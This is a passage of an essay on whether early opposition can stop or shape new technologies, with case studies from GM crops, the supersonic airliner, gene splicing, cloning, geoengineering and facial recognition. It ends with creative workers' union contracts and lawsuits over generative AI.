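American farmers were less locked in than the builders of a half-finished reactor, because they buy seed every year and can switch. The share of land under insect-resistant corn fell after 1999. Habit and sunk costs therefore explain only part of the American result. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares the British movement, which effectively closed the British market to genetically modified crops, with a similar American one that had little effect, and looks for the reason in the two food industries. In Europe, retailers were more concentrated than their suppliers. In the United States, grain handlers and processors were relatively stronger, and shoppers had less influence over them.

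American opponents won a few changes late. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (Pechlaner, 2023) describes how the movement found new tactics after every setback, including local bans and pressure on particular companies. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, but in 2016 Congress replaced it with a weaker national one, which became mandatory in 2022. By then nearly all American soybeans were GM. The campaign had changed the terms on which companies sold GM food, but only long after it had lost any chance of keeping that food off the market.

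### The wheat that never went on sale

If American opponents failed because they were late, they should have done better against GM crops that nobody had adopted yet. Monsanto, which developed the herbicide-tolerant soybeans, had also developed wheat with the same trait and was seeking approval for it in the United States and Canada. It shelved the wheat in May 2004, before selling any.

Environmental and consumer groups opposed GM wheat, as they had opposed GM soybeans. This time, American and Canadian farmers who willingly grew other GM crops joined them, because wheat buyers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere had told the farmers they would refuse GM wheat, according to a press report reposted by CropChoice. North Dakota farmers were already raising the problem with their legislature in 2001, when one told a committee that his GM corn had been "a real problem in the export market".

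Suppose a farmer harvests 40 bushels of wheat an acre and sells them at $4 each, for $160. Genetically modified (GM) seed would save $10 an acre on weed control, but if foreign buyers turn away and the price drops by 10 percent, the farmer loses $16. A neighbor who sticks to ordinary seed also loses $16 and saves nothing. The Canadian Wheat Board complained, in a statement carried by SeedQuest, that no system existed for keeping GM and ordinary wheat apart, so the neighbor couldn't avoid the loss by labeling the grain. One farmer's choice of seed could therefore cost every other farmer money, and even farmers with no interest in GM wheat had a reason to fight it.

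The wheat growers also had standing organizations. The Canadian Wheat Board, which had a legal monopoly on exporting western Canadian wheat, lobbied against the product together with its customers and farm groups.

Monsanto gave business reasons for shelving its genetically modified wheat, pointing out that North American spring wheat acreage had shrunk by nearly 25 percent since 1997, according to The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004). Wheat also received only about $5 million of the company's roughly $500 million annual research budget, according to Down To Earth's *Rounded up*, so Monsanto had little to lose by stopping. But the company also blamed a "lack of widespread wheat industry alignment", in a statement reproduced in the University of Colorado's *Mixed Messages on GMOs*. Opposition and a weak business case probably both contributed to the decision, as they did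 to the cancellation of many reactors.

As with GM food in Europe, the wheat was not yet on the market, a well-placed group expected to lose money from it, and its opponents could name the buyers who would refuse it. None of this was true of American soybeans in 1999. The history of GM potatoes suggests that buyers' refusal matters more than whether a crop is already on sale. American farmers were already growing an insect-resistant potato when fast-food chains and makers of fries, fearing protests, told the farmers they did not want it. Monsanto withdrew the potato in 2001. It had never covered more than a small share of potato land, so growers and processors could do without it.

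European campaigners thus helped to stop a crop in North Dakota without having to persuade many Americans. A group that acts in time in one country can give people in that country's trading partners a financial reason to act in time too.

The wheat growers' fear has since faded. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020 but held back its sale until Brazil, the biggest buyer of Argentine wheat, agreed to import it. American regulators cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024, and the main American wheat growers' groups welcomed the decision.

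### The case that opposition did harm

Critics of the movement say that it kept useful crops from people who needed them far more than Europeans did. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in a 2014 review and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in poorer countries. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in the trade dispute that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops and research on them. The EU replied that it was defending every country's right to assess risks before approving a crop.

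The most serious charge against opponents of these crops concerns Golden Rice, which carries added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version in 2000. Greenpeace opposed the rice from early on, and in 2013 protesters tore up a field trial in the Philippines. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to end its campaign.

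The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had deprived India of about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002. Potrykus blamed the delay mainly on regulations that treat every GM crop as a special danger, and the movement had fought for those regulations.

Opponents reply that the rice was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a better one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that yielded poorly in trials before switching to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, concluded in 2016 that these problems, not activists, had held it back. Greenpeace adds that vitamin capsules, fortified food and more varied diets already work.

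The opponents' reply is strong for the early years, and it undermines the figure of 1.4 million, which assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice by 2002. The reply is much weaker after July 2021, when Philippine regulators approved the rice for planting. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked that permit after a petition from a farmers' group, Greenpeace and others. By then the rice had been fully developed, and regulators in several countries had judged it safe to eat. How many children the ruling harms depends on how many families would have eaten the rice, which nobody has been able to measure.

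### Europe's rules on gene-edited plants

Gene editing lets breeders alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing law on GM crops covered plants made this way. Opponents of GM crops had brought the case, and the ruling extended their victory of the 1990s to a method that barely existed in that decade.

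It held for eight years. The EU's member governments adopted new rules in April 2026, and Parliament approved them on June 17, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) describes the two categories that the rules create. Plants whose changes could have come from conventional breeding will be treated much like ordinary crops once a national authority confirms that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old GM rules. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for New Genomic Techniques regulation* reports that some members of Parliament tried to amend or reject the deal but lacked the votes. The rules take effect after a two-year period for working out the details.

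The opponents kept the full review for gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, which can't enter the lighter category however small the change to their DNA. Crops with those two traits arrived from America in 1996, and the same review stopped them then. But the opponents lost the principle of the 1990 directive, that altering a plant's genes in a laboratory is reason enough for special scrutiny.

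A halt on approvals is easier to undo than the cancellation of a reactor. Companies can apply again with a better product, and scientists can invent a method to which the old objections apply less. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, an early study of the European campaign, called the campaign's success a rare achievement and predicted that changes in world farm markets would make it harder to sustain.

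Supermarkets can still refuse gene-edited food, as they refused GM soy, but shoppers will find it harder to make them do so. The new rules require a label on seed in the more lightly regulated category but not on food made from it, so European shoppers will be in much the same position as Americans were in 1999.

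## Which technologies were stopped before they spread?

The best evidence that opponents can act in time comes from technologies that few people ever used. Examples include Austria's unopened reactor at Zwentendorf, Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat, an American supersonic airliner, human cloning and a Harvard experiment related to cooling the planet. Opponents also won early limits on gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and on police use of facial recognition, but many of these limits did not last. Most of the stopped projects had other problems too, so some might have failed without opposition.

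### The supersonic airliner

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the federal government to funding an airliner that could fly faster than sound. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1974 case history by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, he named three dangers that might justify ending the project: engineers might fail to solve the technical problems, the plane might be uneconomic, and its sonic booms might disturb the public too much. A sonic boom is the thunderlike crack people hear when an aircraft's shock waves reach the ground. It can be heard along the plane's whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide.

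All three dangers became real. Boeing's first design proved impractical, and the plane's planned weight grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. Kennedy's proposal had limited the boom at cruising speed to 1.5 pounds per square foot, but the new design would produce 2. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had exposed Oklahoma City to eight weaker booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate the noise.

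Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* divides the opposition to the supersonic transport (SST) into three phases. Until 1966 it depended largely on one Swedish aeronautics expert, Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then led the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home in his spare time. The league grew to about 4,000 members and later paid for much of the Coalition Against the SST, which ran the final campaign in Congress.

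Shurcliff's group formed in 1967, four years after Kennedy's decision, but Congress had to keep voting money for the plane. It approved the money easily in 1969. In May 1970 the House approved it by only 176 votes to 172, and that December the Senate rejected it. Both houses ended the program in March 1971, and in May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving it, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971).

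Repeated votes make a project vulnerable even when it is popular. Suppose a project needs to win eight votes and has a 90 percent chance in each. If the votes are independent, its chance of surviving them all is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent

A reactor that needs one permit, with the same 90 percent chance of getting it, is much safer.

The plane's weak economics had not been enough to stop it. The Stanford Research Institute had found no economic justification for it before Kennedy's decision, and two reviews that President Nixon commissioned in 1969 were highly unfavorable. Nixon went ahead anyway, and Congress approved the money even though one of the reviews was public by then. A year later the plane had changed little, but environmental groups had made it an issue in the 1970 elections.

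Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew support mainly because it had other priorities for the money, while Suisman calls the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory. Both can be right if anger about the noise led Congress to look closely at a project that didn't make financial sense. The boom also made the finances worse, because an airliner that can't fly at full speed over land can serve fewer routes.

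Supporters replied that 26 airlines still had orders for 122 of the planes, as HistoryNet notes. Such orders were weak evidence of demand. Airlines held 74 options on Concorde, the British and French rival, when it first flew, but only the two countries' state airlines bought the plane.

The FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over American land in 1973, and the ban has lasted more than fifty years. In mid-2026, the agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* proposed replacing it with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on any boom that reaches the ground, about an eighteenth of what Boeing's plane would have produced. The comment period closed on August 17, according to DLA Piper (2026), and a presidential order requires the FAA to finish the noise standards by June 2027.

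### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm about joining genes from different organisms, the recombinant DNA technique that later made GM crops possible. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and the next year participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions. Harvard then planned a special laboratory for some of the riskier work, and several biologists at Harvard and MIT objected.

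Cambridge had no procedure for approving recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that the city council relied instead on a city's old powers to stop anything that might injure public health. It held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day the National Institutes of Health released its national safety guidelines. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on only those experiments that required the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

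The city also appointed a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week and heard both sides like a jury. In December they recommended that the research continue under safety rules. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February 1977 and lost. Vellucci then joined a unanimous vote for the board's rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, these rules went further than the national guidelines by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians a voice on the committees that oversaw the work.

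Opponents delayed some experiments by about seven months and changed the conditions for all of them. Cost and demand had little influence. Scientists' doubts had made the moratorium possible, and the board concluded from its hearings that the remaining risks were manageable.

In 1980 the Swiss company Biogen announced plans for a plant in East Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that Vellucci, by then a councillor, predicted "a giant industry" and had the city revive its board to study rules for manufacturing. Cambridge now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world.

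### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a lamb, Dolly, from an adult sheep. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. European countries opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, and Britain banned cloning people in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United States still has no federal ban. Nobody has shown convincingly that a cloned person has been born.

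People who expected to lose from cloning hardly mobilized against it. Scientists, churches and legislators objected, and nearly nine in ten Americans told pollsters it was wrong. But the procedure was also dangerous, and few people wanted it. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two live births.

The history of in vitro fertilization (IVF) suggests that early disapproval alone would not have stopped human cloning. Scientists and religious leaders raised many of the same objections to IVF before it worked, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund it in 1971, but private donations kept the research going. The first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978, many infertile couples wanted the treatment, and more than ten million children have been born through it since. Cloning offered far fewer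 people something they could not get another way, so governments could ban it without losing much political support.

### The Harvard balloon

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard plan to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and study how the particles behaved. Its scientists wanted to learn about stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. They planned a first flight in northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any particles.

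That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined three environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They warned of catastrophic side effects and of moral hazard, the risk that the prospect of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions. About five weeks later the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024 without flying the balloon.

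Given its timing, the letter is the most likely cause of the postponement, but the final decision came three years later and may have had other causes. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that public pressure raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. His estimate for SPICE, a British balloon experiment that its team canceled in 2012, is only 10 to 30 points. More than 50 organizations eventually signed a letter against SPICE, but its lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a related patent that some of the engineers had applied for.

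Others have continued the work. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million. Swedish groups could embarrass a university that had set up an advisory committee to listen to objections, but they will probably have less influence over a company.

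### City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to bar its police from using facial recognition, software that matches a face in a photograph or video to a named person. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, and the city's police were not using the software at the time. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found in 2018 that related commercial programs, which guess a person's gender from their face, were wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. More than a dozen cities followed San Francisco, several of them after the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020.

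Some limits on police use of facial recognition lasted less than two years. New Orleans banned the software in December 2020, then let police use it for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders rose. Virginia's legislature banned nearly all use by local police in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, the next year. California's ban on its use in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022. San Francisco and Boston kept their bans, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

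These bans were easy to undo because they only stopped individual cities from using the software. Police elsewhere kept buying it and vendors kept improving it, so a city that changed its mind could start using it almost at once. Reviving Boeing's airliner, by contrast, would have meant reassembling its engineers and paying for years of further development.

### Harrison's cases and the objection to them

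In reply to Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, Harrison argues that AI has more in common with technologies that had similar commercial and strategic backing than with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, the source of Harrison's subtitle, "Have We Ever Said No?", argues that general-purpose technologies nearly always spread and that AI will too. Harrison looked at six kinds of technology and estimated how far protest raised the chance of each outcome.

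| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn toward arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on chemicals that destroy ozone, 1970s | 5–25 |
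| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons program, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter world rules on the same chemicals, from 1990 | 1–10 |

An effect of 20 could mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of an outcome from 50 percent to 70 percent. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and he discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. He also chose cases in which protest might have mattered, leaving out the supersonic airliner because he thought technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more.

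In a comment, Mikhail Samin objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians considered uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railroads. Harrison answered that Germany's decision to extend the life of its reactors had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies, and that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital to national security. He accepted that AI might be more strategically important than his examples.

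Harrison's answer shows that protesters have sometimes faced rich or strategically important opponents, but his figures partly support Samin. His estimates are among the lowest where governments were deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons, and among the highest for a university experiment with no product to sell. The gap in money has also widened since 2023, when Harrison put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion. By October 2025, investors valued it at $500 billion.

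### Useful signal or protection for incumbents?

Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects*, compares resistance to acute pain. Pain draws a person's attention to a problem and makes them change what they are doing. He argues that resistance can likewise lead developers to change a technology so that it lasts. Cambridge fits this well, since the objections led to safety rules under which an industry grew. The supersonic ban fits less well. The FAA said in 1973 that its aim was to protect people from booms, and engineers have since found ways to keep booms from reaching the ground. But because the agency banned supersonic speed rather than noise, a company that built a quieter plane still could not sell it for flights over land.

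Evidence that a technology bothers people also helps only if somebody responds to it. The FAA learned from its 1964 tests in Oklahoma City how much people disliked sonic booms, but it then accepted a louder plane.

Bauer also measured how long public controversy took to develop in Europe after a technology's first commercial use. The delay was about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 for information technology and 8 to 10 for biotechnology. The public may be reacting sooner, but three technologies are too few to establish a trend, and the figures depend on the starting date. Cambridge held its hearings only three years after the invention of gene splicing.

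In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, argued that people resist the loss they expect from a technology more than its newness, and that established industries often use public fears to protect themselves at everyone else's expense. Margarine is one of his clearest examples. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886, and from 1902 the tax was ten cents a pound on margarine colored yellow like butter. Until Congress repealed these taxes in 1950, they protected butter producers by raising the price for people who wanted a cheaper spread.

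The two views differ on how opposition should change as a technology improves. People who objected to sonic booms have less reason to object to a plane they can't hear, while dairy farmers had more reason to oppose margarine as it became more like butter. By this test, Bauer is right about the airliner and gene splicing, where the leading opponents had no rival product to protect, and Juma is right about margarine. SCoPEx fits neither view. Its opponents had no business to protect, but a more successful experiment would have worried them more, because they feared that people would come to rely on the technology.

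### What the early successes share

| | Who paid | Who could stop it | Experts who objected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supersonic airliner | Mostly the federal government | Congress, by refusing funds | Physicists and economists | Stopped |
| Gene splicing in Cambridge | Mostly federal grants | The city council | Some Harvard and MIT biologists | Delayed, then changed terms |
| Human cloning | No major sponsor | National governments | Many biologists and ethicists | No confirmed birth |
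| SCoPEx | Donors to Harvard | Harvard | Some climate researchers | Stopped |
| Police facial recognition | Local governments | City councils and legislatures | Some computer scientists | Banned in places, partly reversed |

Public funding helped opponents of the airliner because the politicians who funded it had to answer to voters. Having a single sponsor also made a project easier to stop, since Boeing had no other government to turn to and SCoPEx depended on Harvard. When an experiment or laboratory was named, people nearby learned that it would affect them, as others had from the lists of reactor sites. Organized experts helped officials judge a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

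Cloning had no single sponsor or site, but there was little demand for it. Facial recognition had many sellers and eager customers, and the limits on it were among the first to be loosened. None of the five technologies was earning much money from the general public when opponents acted, so these cases provide little evidence about stopping a product that millions of people already pay for.

These examples also cannot show how often early opposition works, because they were chosen mainly for having been stopped or restricted. Five wins would be a success rate of 50 percent if opponents had mounted ten early campaigns in all, but 1 percent if they had mounted 500, and nobody has a full count. American critics of genetic engineering organized two decades before farmers widely planted genetically engineered crops, and still lost. The early critics of IVF also lost.

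The list also leaves out some wins. A commenter on Harrison's essay pointed out that a technology people stopped tends to look doomed in hindsight, so historians may not count it as a victory for its opponents. The closest figure to a success rate is the 17 percent that Scheidel and colleagues found for early opposition to mines, dams and similar projects, but most of those projects used technology that was already widespread.

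## Why did creative workers organize early against generative AI, and what have they won?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Creative workers began to organize against it in late 2022, when millions of people were already using it. This was still fast compared with the technologies Bauer studied, which took at least eight years to become controversial. Illustrators were protesting within four months of the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download.

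Creative workers still organized too late to influence the decision many of them resented most, which was to train generative models on material that included novels, paintings and photographs. Training means adjusting up to billions of numbers in a model until it can reproduce the patterns in an enormous collection of examples. Developers had already copied those examples by the time the public saw what the models could do.

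| Period | What companies and governments decided | What creative workers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–21 | Developers copy books and online images for training | Little, since few know about it |
| 2022 | OpenAI announces the image model DALL-E 2 in April; Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion in August; OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November | Artists protest on DeviantArt in November and ArtStation in December |
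| 2023 | Film studios reject the writers' first proposals on AI | Three artists sue in January; writers strike from May and actors from July; authors sue OpenAI and Meta |
| 2024 | The studio Lionsgate hires the AI company Runway in September to build a model from its films; Britain proposes in December to loosen copyright | Video game performers strike from July; three authors sue Anthropic in August |
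| 2025 | Netflix discloses in July that it has used generative AI in finished footage | British musicians release a silent album in February; the video game strike ends; authors settle with Anthropic in August |
| 2026 | Britain drops its preferred plan in March; studios agree to four-year contracts | Writers ratify in April and actors in June, without striking |

### Why they moved so quickly

Many illustrators could see at once that they stood to lose from generative AI. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2022 that people had used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, in about 93,000 requests for AI images. Authors got similar evidence a year later, when *The Atlantic* let them search a list of some 183,000 books that developers had used for training. An artist who finds strangers requesting pictures in his style has little reason to hope he will benefit,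 unlike the workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's model.

The early protests won little. In November 2022 the art website DeviantArt launched an image generator and told artists to opt out if they did not want other companies to train on their work. After an outcry, it reversed the default within about a day. In December artists posted copies of a "No AI" sign across ArtStation, where many game and film studios look for illustrators. The site gave artists a tag they could use to ask developers not to train on a picture, but could not enforce it. That month the Concept Art Association, a small American group, began a campaign to raise about $270,000 for a lobbyist.

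Most of these illustrators had no union, but they acted a few months before the unions did. This counts against the prediction that existing organizations act first, although the unions won much more.

Creative workers organized early partly by luck. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, had a three-year contract that expired on May 1, 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, expired two months later. If the writers' contract had expired a year earlier, they would have signed a new one in May 2022, before most of them had heard of generative AI, and their next chance to bargain would have come in 2025.

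AI was not the main reason for the writers' strike, at least at first. In *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*, Carpenter quotes the labor scholar Susan Schurman as saying that pay from streaming was in many ways the union's most important issue until AI came up. Writers could therefore add demands about AI to a fight they were already preparing for, much like the by-product lobbies that Olson described, instead of organizing a campaign from nothing.

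Copyright gave other creative workers a claim they could use immediately. A novelist can sue under existing copyright law, whereas a bookkeeper who loses work to software has to persuade a legislature to pass a new law. Screenwriters usually can't sue, because the studio that hires them owns the copyright in their scripts, but they had a contract to bargain over. Illustrators could sue but had no such contract.

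Creative workers also had public sympathy. In an August 2023 Gallup poll, Americans sided with the writers over the studios by 72 percent to 19. But the same poll found equally strong support for autoworkers against car companies, so the sympathy was probably for workers in general. Fame was a more unusual advantage, since newspapers will report what a well-known singer thinks of a copyright bill.

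### What the 2023 strikes won

The writers were on strike for 148 days. According to Carpenter, the studios rejected the union's early proposals on generative AI but eventually agreed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts under the contract. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was generated by it. Writers could still use AI with the studio's consent.

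The most valuable protection concerned credit and pay. Suppose a writer earns $100,000 for a full script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the protection, a studio could produce a poor draft with AI for almost nothing, then hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The 2023 contract requires the studio to pay and credit that writer for a full script. Starting with an AI draft doesn't lower the writer's fee, so the studio has less reason to produce one.

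The writers did not stop anyone from training AI on their scripts. Their contract only preserved the union's right to argue that such training was illegal or broke the contract, though Schurman described it as preventing the training.

Actors struck for 118 days, until November 2023. They won a requirement that studios get a performer's consent and pay them when making a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of that performer's face, body or voice. Video game performers, who work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract, struck for almost eleven months from July 2024. They won similar rules on consent and the right to suspend consent during a strike.

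These workers controlled a bottleneck, as did the musicians who stopped making records in 1942. AI could not yet write a usable television series or replace its cast, so production largely stopped when writers and actors stopped working. They also demanded terms that studios could accept while continuing to use AI.

### The writers' 2026 contract

Neither union struck when its contract next expired. The writers kept everything they had won on AI in 2023 and gained one new provision. According to the WGA's summary, it requires companies to give written notice when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and it includes a right to request a discussion.

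The full wording is much narrower than that may sound. According to the memorandum of agreement from the WGA (2026), a studio has to give notice only if all of these are true:

- it licenses the material to a company with which it is not affiliated;
- that company pays for the license;
- the material will train a publicly available commercial system;
- the purpose is to create new outputs.

A studio that trains a model for its own use apparently does not have to notify the writers. Lionsgate's deal with Runway for a custom model based on the studio's own library would probably not have required notice. When a license does require notice, the studio must meet the union if asked and discuss "remuneration, if any", but it does not have to pay the writers anything.

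Health insurance, rather than AI, was a central issue in the negotiations. Medical costs had risen quickly while the industry produced fewer jobs, and the companies agreed to put a projected $280 million more into the health fund. Most minimum rates rose by 1.5 percent in the first year, compared with 5 percent in 2023. A union can use its power to strike to bargain for several things at once, and this time the writers used it mostly for health care.

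### The price of an artificial actor

In 2026, actors faced a newer threat from synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular actor. This means no actor can block one by withholding permission to use their face or voice. The best-known example, Tilly Norwood, caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025.

Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that a producer who used a synthetic performer pay the union what a human would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider this "Tilly Tax" because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and they have always been reluctant to accept rules for technology not yet in use. Employers can tell a union that asks early that there is no problem to solve, but if the union waits, they may already depend on the technology.

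The two sides agreed that a producer who wants a synthetic performer in a human role must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the character brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who may award more than the human actor would have earned.

That last detail matters a great deal. Suppose an actor would cost $200,000 and a synthetic performer costs $50,000, so the producer saves $150,000. If the union has an even chance of winning and damages equal the actor's pay, the producer still expects to come out ahead by

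$150,000 − 0.5 × $200,000 = $50,000

But if the arbitrator might award $400,000, the producer expects to lose:

$150,000 − 0.5 × $400,000 = −$50,000

The Tilly Tax would have cost the producer $200,000 every time, so it would have removed the saving without any need for a hearing.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty deters producers, and expects each dispute to take about a month, which they would have to build into their schedules. The uncertainty could also hurt the union, since an early ruling that accepts cheapness or novelty as "value" would weaken the rule for everyone. Nor is the wording a firm promise, since Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes it as saying that producers "do not intend" to use synthetic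 performers in this way.

Another provision directly protects actors' power to halt production by striking. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that studios may not use a performer's digital replica to replace them during a strike. Without this rule, studios could have used replicas of actors who had agreed to be scanned to help break a future strike.

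### Low turnout and a long wait

Both unions' voters approved the contracts by about nine to one, but fewer than half of each union's members voted. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 of more than 11,000 writers voted, compared with roughly 9,000 in 2023. Among actors, turnout was 19.25 percent, about half the 2023 figure, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

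The low turnout could mean that members were satisfied, tired or resigned. The 2023 votes were bound to attract more interest because they ended long strikes that had cost many members their savings, so the low turnout is poor evidence that members had stopped caring about AI. Still, studios will watch for signs that a union could organize another strike, and they saw few in these votes.

The writers' contract runs until May 1, 2030, and the actors' until June 30 of that year. Earlier contracts usually lasted three years, and the studios had wanted the writers to agree to five. A longer contract gives both sides stability, but it also makes them wait longer to renegotiate, and AI can change a lot in four years. Neither Stable Diffusion nor ChatGPT was available to the public four years before the writers' new contract began.

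Until then, studios must still meet the writers' union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of AI, and the actors' union can bargain whenever a producer proposes a synthetic performer. But neither union can easily threaten a strike in the meantime.

### Freelancers without a bargaining table

Illustrators and translators mostly work for many clients, and no single contract covers them all. In a Society of Authors survey of nearly 800 members in January 2024, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. 37 percent of illustrators and 43 percent of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so these figures could be too high for the two professions as a whole.

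Data from online job markets avoid that problem. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork whose work AI could do with those whose work it could not. After ChatGPT's release, the first group got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. New image models had a larger effect on designers and artists, who got 3.7 percent fewer jobs and earned 9.4 percent less. Established freelancers with good reviews were affected too. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job advertisements on another platform and found that image models reduced demand for graphic design and 3D modeling by 17 percent.

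These estimates cover only the first months after each release and much weaker models than those of 2026. They also leave out illustrators who get their work from publishers instead of online platforms. By these estimates, a freelancer who earned $2,000 a month would lose $188, which is painful but far too little to pay for a campaign, and no single client is responsible for the loss.

Translators had been losing work for longer and probably suffered as much as illustrators did, but they attracted less attention. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions and estimated that Google Translate had kept about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. No single release had made those losses obvious, and few readers could have named a translator whose style a machine had copied.

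American antitrust law also hinders freelancers, because it generally lets employees bargain together over pay but treats independent contractors as competing businesses, which may not fix prices. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2022 allowing many self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively, but these workers still need to organize and find one or more clients willing to negotiate.

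Bargaining with AI developers is even harder to do alone. Suppose a model is trained on a million books and would be worth $2 billion less without them. That averages $2,000 per book, but removing any single book would make no noticeable difference. An author who negotiates alone can therefore expect almost nothing, while a million authors acting together could ask for up to $2,000 each. The closest most authors have come to acting together is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

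### The $1.5 billion settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's downloading of a library of pirated books. The next month he let the three authors sue on behalf of a class that also included publishers (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Anthropic agreed in August to pay $1.5 billion.

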